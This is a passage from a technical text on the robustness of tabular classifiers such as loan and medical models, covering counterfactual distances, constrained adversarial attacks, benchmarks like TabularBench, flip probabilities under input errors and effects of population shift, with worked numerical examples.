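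ComplAI's robustness score is the average HEOM distance to the nearest counterfactual found, calculated for each class. The search starts from the nearest training case with the other decision, then restores as many of the person's own values as it can without changing that decision. This is quick, but the result mixes two people's values, so it may combine one person's loan amount with another's instalment.

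### Pricing a change

A cost-weighted distance, such as the one Kireev and colleagues use in place of a norm, adds up the costs of the individual changes, with a separate cost for each change of category. For training, they use a faster version that allows partial switches between categories. A partial switch costs the same fraction of the cheapest switch, so if that switch costs $2, going halfway costs $1. Partial switches are impossible in reality, but the calculated cost of a real change is never higher than its actual cost. A model that is robust to every change this version allows within a budget is therefore also robust to every real change within that budget.

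The effort needed to change a feature is hard to measure, so Pawelczyk and colleagues propose using percentiles instead. They imagine a 22-year-old without a degree whom a bank has refused credit. She could reduce her card debt from $5,000 to $3,500 and increase her savings from $200 to $600, moving 20 percentiles on each for a total of 40. Alternatively, she could raise her monthly income from $2,500 to $10,000 and cut her other loans from five to two, for a total of 75 percentiles. Percentiles, like standard deviations, put features on a common scale but depend on the population, and moving one percentile in income may take far more effort than moving one percentile in savings.

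### Constraints and fixed features

Some features depend on others. Suppose an applicant wants to borrow €10,000 over 36 months at 1% interest a month. The usual formula gives a monthly instalment of

10,000 × 0.01 / (1 − 1.01⁻³⁶) = €332.14.

The lender refuses her with a score margin of −0.2. Its model adds 0.01 for each euro off the instalment and subtracts 0.07 for each extra month, and the loan amount matters only through the instalment. A search that changes one feature at a time will lower the instalment by €20 and report that this flips the decision. But the instalment can't change while the loan's amount, rate and term stay the same.

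Borrowing €602 less would lower the instalment by €20 and get her approved. Extending the term to 39 months would lower it by €21, but the model would deduct 0.21 for the extra months, which cancels nearly all the gain. No other term would bring her to the cut-off either. If the rate is fixed, the nearest possible change that would get her approved is therefore a smaller loan.

Other features are fixed, so a search can't change them. Take an applicant with 2 points who has a savings account but no home and started her job last month. If she can't buy a home before her application closes, no permitted change gets her approved. Her distance is infinite, which makes the average over all applicants infinite too. An institution should therefore report the share of cases that no permitted change can flip. A robustness distribution can include these cases, since they count as unflipped at every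 budget.

Which features to hold fixed depends on whether the analysis is about cheating or data errors. An applicant can't change her age to get a loan, but a clerk can mistype it, so age should be held fixed in the first case and allowed to vary in the second.

### Integer programs and searches

An integer program can include all of these rules. For the homeowner with a steady job and no savings account, let h, j and s be her new values for home, job and savings, each 0 or 1. The program minimises the number of changes,

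(1 − h) + (1 − j) + s, subject to 3h + 2j + 2s ≤ 3.

It finds two solutions with one change each, either losing the home or losing the steady job. A weighted distance would multiply each term by the weight assigned to that change.

Adding the constraint h = 1 fixes home ownership. One-hot columns need a constraint that they add up to 1. A rule such as "anyone with a mortgage owns a home" becomes m ≤ h, where m is 1 for people with a mortgage. The instalment formula isn't linear, but if the lender offers only a few rates and terms, the instalment is a fixed multiple of the loan for each combination. A 0-or-1 variable can then select the combination, much as it switches a ReLU unit on or off. If the solver finds that no solution exists, this proves that no permitted change flips the decision.

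When a model is too complicated for an integer program, a search can try permitted rows directly. Kireev and colleagues treat each permitted row as a point in a network and connect rows that differ in one feature. The length of each connection is the cost of that change. Numerical features can take only values on a grid. A search that always extends the lowest-cost route finds the minimum cost of a flip on that grid, but may have to visit a huge number of rows. Their faster search repeatedly makes the change that raises the target score most per unit of cost. In their tests, the flips it found had costs close to the minimum. If the faster search finds no flip, it can't prove that none exists, as an integer program can.

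### CERTIFAI's genetic search

*CERTIFAI* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2019) searches using only the model's decisions. The search starts with random rows that receive the other decision and keeps those closest to the person's row. It then changes some of their entries at random and swaps entries between rows. It discards rows that no longer receive the other decision and repeats the cycle many times. The user can fix features or limit their ranges.

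These limits matter in their example from the Pima diabetes data, which contain 768 records with eight features. For one person whom a neural network considered at risk, the search without limits lowered her body mass index from 35.3 to 10.1, which is too low to survive. With limits, it lowered her glucose level from 115 to 71. For another person, the search without limits added ten years to her age.

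Sharma and colleagues score robustness as the average distance found divided by the typical distance between two cases in the same class. The table shows their results for two medical datasets.

| Model | Pima diabetes, score | Pima diabetes, accuracy | Breast cancer, score | Breast cancer, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.074 | 73.25% | 0.081 | 95.80% |
| Support vector machine | 0.387 | 81.42% | 0.121 | 96.50% |
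| Neural network | 0.486 | 98.61% | 0.124 | 96.50% |

They conclude that the neural network is the most robust of the three. On the diabetes data, the network's score is more than six times the tree's, and they attribute the tree's low score to its poor fit. The tree also scores lowest on the breast cancer data, where all three models are about equally accurate, so poor fit can't fully explain its low scores.

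The comparison is weak evidence for two reasons. First, as the attacks on TabPFN showed, a search may miss more nearby prediction changes for one type of model than for another. An exact method would show whether the search missed any for the tree. Second, the accuracy figures look doubtful. Sharma and colleagues report 99.6% accuracy for another neural network on a test set of a fifth of the diabetes records, or about 154 cases, but a single error would reduce accuracy to 99.4%.

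### Cost and utility instead of imperceptibility

Research on image classifiers usually requires an attack's changes to be imperceptible. Kireev and colleagues argue that this requirement makes little sense for tabular data. It's unclear whether changing a transaction from $200 to $201 is perceptible, and a fraudster who gets away with changing it from $200 to $2,000 doesn't care whether the change is perceptible. They also don't require the altered row to keep its true class, because a change that the attacker can afford and that gets past the model is a threat either way.

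They also account for what the attacker gains. An attack's utility is the gain minus the cost, so a fraudster who must spend $300 to evade detection will do so for a $2,000 transaction but not for a $200 one. If the gain doesn't depend on how the attacker alters the row, this is equivalent to giving each case its own budget.

This made a large difference in one of their two main attack tests. In the first test, the attacker could buy older accounts, likes and retweets to make Twitter bots look human. In the second test, the attacker could change the card type, email domain and device of a fraudulent payment. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network.

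| Attacker's limit | Twitter bots | Payment fraud |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 68% |
| Cost must not exceed gain | 22% | 56% |

Most possible attacks on the bot detectors would have lost money, while most of those on the fraud detectors would have at least broken even. Kireev and colleagues also report that defences which treat every case as equally valuable can make a model less robust against attackers who care about profit.

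Their third dataset describes 300,000 home loan applicants. The attacker could change 28 of the 33 features, including the time of the loan appointment. But in all three datasets they avoided features that depend on each other, so these tests don't show how constraints affect robustness.

### TabularBench

Constraints are central to the TabularBench benchmark (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024). It assumes that a monitoring system rejects any row that violates a constraint. The benchmark tests more than 200 neural networks of five designs on five datasets, which cover credit, intensive care, phishing, malware and botnets. Some networks had ordinary training and others had adversarial training, which adds attacked examples. Many also learned from synthetic rows. The attack first follows gradients, with a penalty for violating constraints. It also uses a genetic search that aims for a wrong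 decision, a small change and few violations.

The credit dataset, LCLD, has about 1.2 million loan requests with 28 features and nine non-linear constraints. The attacker tries to turn refusals into approvals. These are the results in per cent without synthetic rows:

| Network | Accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
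|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

After ordinary training, the networks' accuracies differ by only 3 percentage points, while their robust accuracies range from 0 to 54%. Adversarial training made two networks far more robust, barely helped a third and ruined the other two. TabNet's accuracy of zero suggests that the figures cover only the class under attack. Four fifths of the requests belong to one class, so a network that gave every request the same answer would still be right for 20% or 80% of all requests.

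Simonetto and colleagues found that ignoring constraints makes models look more robust than they are. This is probably because real attacks are imperfect. An attack that ignores the constraints can search rows that the monitoring system would reject and miss a valid row that flips the prediction. An exact search would not make models look more robust, because removing a constraint keeps every permitted row and adds new ones, so the true distance can only shrink or stay the same.

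For networks with ordinary training, robustness to unconstrained attacks was unrelated to robustness under the constraints. A lender that used an unconstrained attack to compare models might therefore choose the wrong one.

### Is the altered row coherent?

A row can satisfy every written rule and still look wrong to an expert. Itzhakev and colleagues address this problem in intensive-care data, where some entries belong to a clinical scoring system and depend on measurements that the dataset doesn't contain. For each dependent feature, they train a regression model on genuine rows to predict it from the other features. When an attack changes a row, the model predicts a new value for that feature. The method doesn't work if features depend on each other in a circle.

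They then test whether the altered row resembles genuine rows in the class the model now assigns it. This is stricter than comparing it with all rows, because a slightly altered refusal may look normal among refused applicants but unusual among approved ones. They use two detectors: an isolation forest, which measures how easily random splits separate a row from the rest, and an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs rows and reconstructs unusual ones less accurately.

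On the intensive-care data, the isolation forest flagged 95% to 97% of the rows altered by the boundary attack, which queries the model repeatedly, but only 20% to 30% of those altered by HopSkipJump. Both detectors flagged less than 30% of the rows altered by substitute-based attacks that chose influential features. The false alarm rate on genuine rows was about 3% to 4%. These tests used tree-based models, which TabularBench leaves out.

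Detection rates help judge which flips are realistic, but an unflagged row may still be impossible. An unusual row also isn't necessarily impossible, since some real patients are unusual. An institution should use hard constraints to exclude impossible rows, and coherence tests to decide which of the remaining flips deserve a closer look.

### What probability adds when distances tie

The points score allows eight combinations of conditions but only two distances, and for six of the combinations, changing one condition would reverse the decision. Many combinations at the same distance have different probabilities of default. Applicants with 4 and 5 points are equally close to refusal, but 20% of those with 4 points will default, compared with 11% of those with 5.

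Probability also shows how much a change matters. If the homeowner with a steady job turns out not to own her home, her repayment probability falls from 0.89 to 0.50. If she turns out to have changed jobs recently, it falls to 0.67. Both errors flip the decision, but she is much less likely to repay in the first case.

Probability can't replace the count, even though the log-odds of a points score are a weighted sum, as in logistic regression. Probability and distance rank applicants the same way in logistic regression because features can change by any amount, but here only whole conditions can change. Suppose another lender has four conditions worth 5, 2, 2 and 2 points, and its points correspond to the same probabilities as before. One applicant meets the 5-point condition and one other, for 7 points and a probability of 0.97. Another meets the three 2-point conditions, for 6 points and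 a probability of 0.94. With a cut-off of 4, the second applicant can lose any one condition and still be approved. The first drops to 2 points if she loses the 5-point condition, so the lender should verify that condition first, despite her higher probability.

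## How likely is a realistic input error to flip the decision?

The boundary distance measures how large an error must be to flip a decision, but not how likely such an error is. The flip probability is the chance that a random error drawn from a stated distribution changes the decision. It counts every error that would flip the decision, not only the smallest, and weights each by its likelihood.

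### The definition

Write e for the error and p(e) for its probability density. Let L(e) equal 1 if the model decides differently about x + e than about x, and 0 otherwise. Then

flip probability = ∫ L(e) p(e) de.

This is the expected value of L, or the long-run share of errors that flip the decision. Scher and Trügler call one minus this number "real-world-robustness". They let the error distribution differ from case to case, so a lender could assume larger income errors for the self-employed. Their printed formula also divides by the integral of L alone, which must be a mistake. The density p already integrates to 1, and the extra denominator is infinite when the boundary is a straight line. Their sampling procedure estimates the plain expectation given here.

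The idea comes from research on image classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) measured how often a network's answers flip across a whole test set. Mangal, Nori and Orso argued in *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) that worst-case robustness is too strict for practical networks, and proposed requiring robustness with a probability of at least 1 − ε instead. Scher and Trügler apply the idea to individual predictions.

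A loan applicant's flip probability is the chance that wrong entries on her form would change the lender's decision. It is easy to confuse with the model's predicted probability, which for the applicant at (1, 1) is a 12% chance of default, even if every entry on her form is right.

### Linear scores and correlated errors

With a linear score, an error e changes the score margin by w·e, where w is the list of weights. Suppose the errors are normally distributed around zero. Their covariance matrix, S, holds the variance of each feature's error and the extent to which errors in different features occur together. Then w·e is also normal, with mean zero and variance wᵀSw. An approval flips if w·e falls below −f(x), and a refusal flips if w·e exceeds |f(x)|. Either way,

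flip probability = Φ(−|f(x)| / √(wᵀSw)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The ratio in this formula is also a distance to the decision boundary. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a change δ as √(δᵀS⁻¹δ), so a change counts as small if errors that large are common in its direction. If S = AAᵀ and δ = Au, the Mahalanobis size of δ is the ordinary length of u, and the score margin changes by (Aᵀw)·u. A change of size 1 can therefore move the margin by at most the length of Aᵀw, which is √(wᵀSw). Dividing |f(x)| by this length gives the size of the smallest change that flips the decision, just as dividing by the dual norm did earlier.

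For the applicant at (1, 1), the score margin is x₁ + x₂ = 2. If the error in each feature has a variance of 1 and the two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the score error is 2 + 2ρ. A variance of 1 corresponds to standard deviations of €10,000 and four years, which are unrealistically large but keep the arithmetic simple.

| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of score error | Mahalanobis distance | Flip probability |
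|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.63 | 3.16 | 0.08% |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 7.9% |
| +0.8 | 1.90 | 1.05 | 14.6% |

Her Euclidean distance is 1.41 and her predicted probability is 0.88 in every row, yet the flip probability in the last row is more than 180 times that in the first. Positively correlated errors, which would occur if some applicants exaggerated everything on the form, tend to push the score in the same direction. Negatively correlated errors mostly cancel out. They would occur if a lender's file sometimes described an applicant's previous job, which she held for longer but which paid less, making her tenure too high and her income too low.

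If everyone has the same error distribution, the flip probability of a linear score ranks cases on each side of the cut-off exactly as the score margin does. The rankings can differ when error distributions vary between people. Suppose a salaried applicant has a score margin of 1, but her employer has confirmed her data, so her input errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 and are uncorrelated. Her flip probability is 0.9%. The applicant at (1, 1) is twice as far from the boundary but has uncorrelated errors with a standard deviation of 1, which are more than eight times as likely to flip the decision.

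### Correlated errors or correlated features?

Income and tenure may be correlated among applicants because experienced staff earn more, but errors in the two entries need not be correlated, since a clerk who mistypes an income may copy the tenure correctly. Which correlation an analyst needs depends on the question.

Only the correlation between errors matters for whether measuring the same person again would change the decision. The woman in the statin example has a blood pressure 12.2 mmHg below her cut-off. If her true value is 130 mmHg and the error in a single reading has a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, one reading would put her over the cut-off 6.4% of the time. Averaging three readings with independent errors lowers this to 0.4%, but if a badly fitting cuff causes the same error in all three, it stays at 6.4%.

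Both correlations matter if the lender wants to know whether an applicant's true data would have led to a different decision. If the applicant at (1, 1) now has independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, centring them on her recorded data gives a flip probability of 0.23%. But errors then account for a quarter of the variance in the recorded data, so high recorded values are, on average, too high. If the true values are normal and uncorrelated, the best estimate of hers is (0.75, 0.75), and the chance that she truly belongs below the cut-off is 0.72%. If the true values have a correlation of −0.8, both features are rarely high together, so error probably explains more of her recorded values, and the chance rises to 4.2%.

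Noise with the same correlations as the features is the right kind for testing whether a model treats similar people similarly. Prakash, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), who work in model risk management at the American bank Wells Fargo, run this test in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*. They add normal noise with these correlations so that the altered rows look like real customers. They measure how much the predicted probability moves, not whether a decision flips.

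They compared this correlated noise with independent noise on credit-card data from Taiwan, with the noise's standard deviation set at 5% of each feature's own. Predictions moved 12% to 17% more under correlated noise for the three models tested (a linear model, boosted trees and a neural network). Each customer's monthly bills and payments tend to rise and fall together, and, as in the two-feature example, noise that moves them together has a larger effect. The models' ranking stayed the same. These figures cannot replace the probability that a data error flips a decision, because an error in May's bill need not come with one in June's.

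### Two objections to distance

Scher and Trügler argue that distance to the nearest counterfactual can't measure robustness to accidental errors. Their first objection is that distance depends on a single point of the boundary, while the flip probability depends on the whole region beyond the boundary, and therefore on the boundary's shape. Their example is a rule that accepts a case only if both features exceed a minimum, like the earlier lender's minimums for income and tenure. The table shows three applicants to that lender, all at a Euclidean distance of 1 from the boundary, with independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5.

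| Applicant | Decision | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|
| exceeds both minimums by 1 | approve | 4.5% |
| exceeds one minimum by 1 and the other by 4 | approve | 2.3% |
| falls short of both minimums by 0.71 | refuse | 0.6% |

An error in either feature can lose the first applicant her approval, but in practice the second can lose hers only through an error in one of them. The third applicant's decision changes only if both features contain errors in her favour.

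Their second objection applies even when the boundary is straight. Two cases can be equally far from it but differ in flip probability because their errors tend to point in different directions, as in the table of correlations. Scher and Trügler show that replacing distance with the probability of an error that leads exactly to the nearest counterfactual fails because of the first objection. The first two applicants in the table above have equally probable nearest counterfactuals but different flip probabilities. Mahalanobis distance deals fully with the second objection but not with the first.

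These objections don't apply to deliberate manipulation. The gap between deliberate and accidental changes grows with the number of features. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, cite theory and experiments suggesting that with d features, an attack can change a network's answer at only about 1/√d of the size a random error would need. For example, if a linear score has 100 features with independent errors of standard deviation 1, the total error has a Euclidean length of about 10 but typically moves the input only about 1 toward or away from the boundary. A deliberate change of length 1 could move it as far.

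### Flowers, radar signals and fog

Scher and Trügler compared the two measures on three datasets. The first was the Iris data, which describe flowers by four measurements. They kept two species and trained a random forest of ten small trees. The second was a set of radar signals with 32 numeric features, which they classified with a neural network. For each test case, they drew 10,000 normally distributed errors and counted how many flipped the decision, and they used search programs to find the nearest counterfactual.

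The two measures ranked some cases differently, and they agreed best at one particular assumed error size. That size depends on the classifier, while the size of real errors depends on the application, so the two will rarely match. Many cases had very different distances but flip probabilities close to zero, because extra distance barely affects the flip probability once a case is far enough from the boundary. Replacing independent errors with randomly correlated ones changed the results noticeably for the flowers but little for the radar signals.

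The third test is more realistic because it used input errors estimated from data. A neural network used ten weather variables to predict whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria would be below 10 km. The variables came from a coarse-grid reconstruction of past weather, which has ten slightly different versions for every hour. Scher and Trügler used the differences between these versions to estimate each variable's uncertainty and the correlations between errors, separately for each hour. Most predictions had almost no chance of flipping, and none had a flip probability above 50%.

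This upper limit is what one would expect from a fairly flat boundary. If the boundary is straight and the errors are centred on zero, the probability of a flip can't exceed 50%. The probability can be higher near a corner. For example, if an applicant exceeds both of the lender's minimums by only 0.1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, her approval has a 66% chance of flipping.

The tests used only ten versions of the weather, which is too few to estimate the correlations among ten variables properly. The estimate always assigns zero error to at least one combination of variables. The distances are also only upper bounds, because they came from searches, including DeepFool for the fog model. Some of the disagreement in the rankings may reflect poor searches rather than a real difference between distance and flip probability. An exact method could have settled this for the forest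 of ten small trees.

### Exact flip probabilities for trees

A decision tree divides the inputs into boxes, so its flip probability is the total probability that an error moves the input into a box with the other decision. An earlier example had an approved applicant at (2, 4) and two leaves where applicants are refused. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, she reaches the first leaf when x₁ ends up between 3 and 5 and x₂ is at most 2, which has a probability of 0.157 × 0.023 = 0.36%. She reaches the second when x₂ exceeds 6.5, which has a probability of 0.62%, so her flip probability is 0.98%. The first leaf is nearer under both the Euclidean and the largest-change norm, but the second accounts for most of the flips because reaching it takes an error in only one feature.

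Schweimer and Scher (2022), in *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions*, extend this calculation to random forests and boosted trees:

1. Collect every threshold that any tree applies to each feature.
2. Cut the input space along all of these thresholds, which produces a grid of boxes.
3. Run the whole model on the centre of each box to find its decision, which is the same everywhere in the box.
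4. Add up the probability that the error leads into a box with the original decision. One minus this total is the flip probability.

Averaging the flip probabilities of separate trees would be wrong, for the same reason that checking trees separately gave misleading distances.

If the errors are independent, the probability of a box is the product of one probability per feature. Correlated normal errors require a standard numerical integration. The method also handles many other distributions, such as skewed income errors, by converting each threshold to the standard normal value at the same percentile, adjusting the correlations and then proceeding as for normal errors.

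The number of boxes limits the method. A feature with k thresholds has k + 1 intervals, and the number of boxes is the product of these counts across all features. Ten features with 50 thresholds each produce about 10¹⁷ boxes. Schweimer and Scher needed between 2.5 and 15 minutes per image for a forest of five small trees with 25 features. Ignoring boxes outside a region that contains at least 99% of the errors cut the time to between 1 and 99 seconds. This shortcut can change the result by at most one percentage point, and in their tests on flower data the difference appeared only in the fifth decimal place. An error of one percentage point would be too large for a lender interested in flip probabilities of 0.1%. A single tree doesn't need the grid, because its leaves already divide the inputs into boxes that don't overlap.

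### Counting flips in random samples

Monte Carlo sampling works for any model. An analyst draws many random errors, adds each to the person's data, runs the model and counts how often the decision changes. If the true flip probability is P, the share of flips among n draws has a standard error of √(P(1 − P)/n). With 10,000 draws, the estimate for the applicant with a flip probability of 7.9% would typically be off by about 0.3 percentage points.

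If no draw flips the decision, the estimated flip probability and its standard error are both zero. This is misleading, so an upper limit is a better summary. With a flip probability of P, the chance that all n draws leave the decision unchanged is (1 − P)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when P is about 3/n, so the analyst can say with 95% confidence that the flip probability is below 3/n. For 1,000 draws, the limit is 0.3%. The applicant with errors correlated at −0.8 has a flip probability of 0.08%, and 1,000 draws would show no flips for her 46% of the time.

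Scher and Trügler seem too pessimistic in considering sampling suitable only for models with few features. They argue that a sample can't explore the whole region around an input when there are many features, but the standard error of the estimated flip probability depends on that probability and the number of draws, not on the number of features. Schweimer and Scher's comparison supports this. They checked their box method against a million random draws on trees with between 9 and 100 features, and the results differed only from the third decimal place on. Many features do make it harder to specify how the errors are correlated.

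### Counts and categories

Errors in categories need a transition matrix, which lists the probability of each category being the right one when the file shows another. Take the nurse from an earlier example. Her score margin is 0.3, and would be 0.1 if she were a clerk and −0.5 if she were a driver. Suppose that among people recorded as nurses, 3% are really clerks and 1% are drivers. Suppose also that errors in her other entries move the score by a normal amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. Her flip probability is then

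0.96 × Φ(−3) + 0.03 × Φ(−1) + 0.01 × Φ(5) = 1.6%.

Most of this comes from the 1% chance that she is a driver, which distance on one-hot columns couldn't show. Scher and Trügler describe the matrix as symmetric, but real mistakes may not be symmetric. If "clerk" is the default entry on a form, nurses will be recorded as clerks far more often than clerks are recorded as nurses.

The flip probability can also differ between cases that are equally far from the decision boundary. In the earlier points score, every applicant who meets exactly two of the three conditions is one change from refusal. Suppose the entry for home ownership is wrong in 1% of files, the job entry in 5% and the savings entry in 10%, independently of each other. The flip probability is 5.4% for an applicant with a home and a steady job, 10.4% for one with a home and savings, and 14.4% for one with a steady job and savings.

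Prakash and colleagues handle counts by adding noise and rounding to the nearest whole number. A count then changes only if the noise is at least 0.5, so they had to increase the noise for these features to get any changes. To estimate a flip probability, it is simpler to specify the error directly, for example by assuming that 2% of files omit one late payment.

For categorical features, they treat two values as close if customers with those values default at similar rates. To keep altered rows realistic, they replace a customer's values only with combinations that occur in the training data. But two jobs, for example, can have similar default rates without being easy to confuse, so a lender interested in data errors would do better to check a sample of files and count the mistakes.

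### The nearest failure point

Structural engineers have a similar problem when they estimate the chance that random loads and material defects will cause a structure to fail. Their first-order reliability method links this probability to a distance. *Adaptive Importance Sampling based Neural Network framework for Reliability and Sensitivity Prediction* describes it in a study of composite materials. In that 2020 paper, the steps are as follows, with "flip" in place of "failure":

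1. Transform the errors into independent standard normal variables, so that zero error lies at the origin.
2. Find the point on the boundary that is nearest to the origin. It has the highest probability density of all boundary points, so engineers call it the most probable failure point.
3. Call its distance from the origin β, the reliability index.
4. Replace the boundary with its tangent plane at this point. The flip probability is then about Φ(−β).

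For normal errors, β is the Mahalanobis distance to the boundary, so the result is exact for a linear score. For a curved boundary, the method improves on the linearised distance by placing the tangent plane at the nearest boundary point instead of at the person's data. Once that point is known, a model that flattens out far from the boundary therefore doesn't distort the result.

Scher and Trügler's first objection still applies to the method. All three applicants in the table for the lender with two minimums have a β of 2, so the method gives each of them a flip probability of 2.3%. That is half the true value for the first applicant, correct for the second and almost four times the true value for the third.

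A verifier can use β to guarantee an upper bound on the flip probability, but the bound loosens quickly as features are added. If no error with a Mahalanobis size below 2 flips the decision, the flip probability is at most the probability of an error of size 2 or more, which is 13.5% with two features and 95% with ten. If the boundary is straight and at the same distance, the flip probability is 2.3% regardless of the number of features.

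The nearest failure point also makes sampling more efficient when flips are rare. In importance sampling, the analyst draws errors around this point, where about half flip the decision, and weights each flip to correct for how much more often it was drawn than it would occur in practice. For the applicant with a flip probability of 0.08%, 1,000 such draws give a standard error of about 6% of the true value, compared with 113% for 1,000 ordinary draws. Bai, Huang and colleagues, in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, study this kind of sampling for models whose boundary has several important points. Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, use adversarial attacks to find where to sample. They acknowledge that their estimate depends on how well the attack works, so failed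 attacks like those on TabPFN could make it unreliable.

Another approach estimates the probability of rare flips in stages. Tit and colleagues' 2023 method starts with a set of random errors, replaces those far from causing a flip with copies of those closer to it, moves the copies at random and repeats. The final estimate is the product of one factor per stage, and each factor is easy to estimate. Using the gradient to guide the moves helped clearly when the true probability was 10⁻¹², but much less when it was 10⁻⁶. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) tested only whether the probability was below a critical level. That may be all a lender needs, since nobody knows the distribution of typing errors well enough to tell a probability of one in a million from one in a billion.

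### Random noise on heart and tumour data

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, measure how noise affects a network's average error on a whole test set, rather than the probability that an individual decision flips. For classification they use the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes. They add normally distributed noise to the numeric features many times and report the 95th percentile of the resulting errors. They leave categorical features unchanged because they argue that changing someone's gender, for example, would change the meaning of the whole record.

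Their breast cancer network started with an error of 0.020, which doubled when the noise reached 0.30 of each feature's standard deviation. Their heart disease network started at 0.106, and its error had not quite doubled when the noise reached a full standard deviation. Yet their overall index ranks the breast cancer network as more robust. The index compares only the shapes of the two curves, after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1, so it does not measure how much the error grows.

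Neither comparison is fair. The noise affected all 30 features of the tumour data but only nine of the 28 in the heart data. Doubling a small error is also less serious than doubling a large one, and the tumour network's doubled error was still less than half the heart network's error without noise.

### When nobody knows the error distribution

All of these calculations require an error distribution, and a lender may know only roughly how large its errors are. For a linear score, it can still calculate an upper limit on the flip probability, though the limit is higher when it knows less about the errors. For the applicant at (1, 1) with error variances of 1, the flip probability is 7.9% if the errors are normal and uncorrelated. If the errors are jointly normal but their correlation is unknown, the probability is at most 15.9%, which occurs when the correlation is 1. If the lender knows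 only that the errors average zero and have these variances, the limit is 50% by Cantelli's inequality, which bounds how often a variable can be far from its mean.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, apply the same principle to neural networks. They define a set of possible error distributions, all limited to a maximum error size, and measure robustness under the one that makes the network least likely to classify an input correctly. They prove that this value is at most the robustness under any single distribution in the set and at least the robustness to the worst possible error. If the set includes distributions that always produce the same error, the measure equals the worst-case value, because one of them always produces the worst error. The choice of the set therefore determines how cautious the measure is, and that choice still requires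 knowledge of the application.

They search for the worst distribution by training a small network that proposes mixtures of normal distributions, which may differ between inputs. On three sets of photographs, measured robustness was lower under these mixtures than under the fixed distributions that researchers commonly assume. But the search can miss an even worse distribution, just as an attack can miss a nearer counterfactual, so the result isn't a guaranteed lower limit. They tested only images, where the same kind of noise can affect every pixel. A lender would have to define a set of distributions that covers mistyped incomes, unrecorded late payments and wrong job categories together.

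## Does distance still protect when the population or the model changes?

A flip probability accounts for errors in a person's data. But a decision based on perfect data can still go wrong because the population has changed since the lender fitted its model, or because the lender has fitted a new one. Distance to the old boundary protects only partly against these changes. An applicant's protection depends mostly on her score margin and on how many training cases resembled her.

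Boundary distance measures how far an applicant is from the model's decision boundary, but the correct boundary determines whom the lender should approve. The correct boundary is where the true probability reaches the cut-off.

| What changes | Model's boundary | Correct boundary | Calibration of the model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of applicants | stays | stays | certain to survive only if it was strong |
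| Outcome rate | stays | moves | lost |
| Link between features and outcome | stays | moves | lost |
| Model, through refitting | moves | stays | depends on the new fit |

### A different mix of applicants

Suppose a lender starts advertising to young people, who have spent less time in their jobs, but applicants with the same data repay as often as before. The correct boundary doesn't move, and each applicant's distance from it in euros and years stays the same. But more applicants may now be close to the boundary, in which case input errors will flip more decisions.

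A strongly calibrated model, whose predicted probabilities are right for every combination of features, remains calibrated when the mix of features in the population changes. Weaker forms of calibration can fail. Suppose half of the applicants with a predicted probability of 0.88 are salaried and repay 92% of the time, and the other half are self-employed and repay 84% of the time. The average is 88%, as predicted. If three quarters of new applicants with this prediction are self-employed, only 86% will repay.

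### A rise in defaults

By Bayes' rule, an applicant's odds of repayment are the overall odds multiplied by a ratio: how common her data are among people who repay, divided by how common they are among people who default. If defaults rise from 5% to 10% but both groups look the same as before, only the overall odds change. Everyone's log-odds then change by

ln(0.90/0.10) − ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.75.

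Suppose the lender uses the original loan model, f(x) = x₁ + x₂, for customers of whom 5% default. These customers must be safer than the applicants whose data the lender used to standardise the features, since the average applicant in that group had even odds of repayment. The table shows the correct values before and after the rise, with a cut-off of 0.5.

| Applicant | Score margin | Repayment probability | Euclidean distance to correct boundary |
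|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 → 1.25 | 0.88 → 0.78 | 1.41 → 0.89 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.6 → −0.15 | 0.65 → 0.46 | 0.42 → 0.10, now on the other side |
| (−1, −1) | −2 → −2.75 | 0.12 → 0.06 | 1.41 → 1.94 |

An uncorrected model still gives the old values and approves everyone with a positive margin, although the lender should now refuse those within 0.53 of the old boundary. Refused applicants are now farther from approval, so a lender that mainly fears a rise in defaults has little reason to use the same safety distance for approvals and refusals.

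Once the lender knows the new default rate, it can easily correct for the change by subtracting 0.75 from every score. But loans take time to default, so the lender learns the rate late. The lender must also check that new defaulters resemble the old ones. Such a resemblance is more plausible in diagnosis, where a disease may become more common while causing the same symptoms. In lending, a rise in defaults may come from one struggling industry, which changes the link between features and repayment.

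In the loan model, the boundary moves by the same distance everywhere, but in other models it may not. The lender with minimums for income and tenure has a score margin of 2x₁x₂. Lowering the log-odds by 0.75 reduces the distance to the boundary from 1 to 0.55 at (1, 1), but only from 0.5 to 0.41 at (4, 0.5).

### A change in the link between features and outcome

In the earlier recession example, everyone's log-odds fell by 3, enough to make the approval at (1, 1) wrong. A change can also affect applicants differently. Suppose job tenure stops predicting repayment, so that the true log-odds become x₁ alone. The applicant at (1, 1) still has true log-odds of 1, so her approval remains correct. An applicant at (−1, 3) had the same original margin (2), probability and distance (1.41), but her true log-odds are now −1 because only her tenure had raised them above zero.

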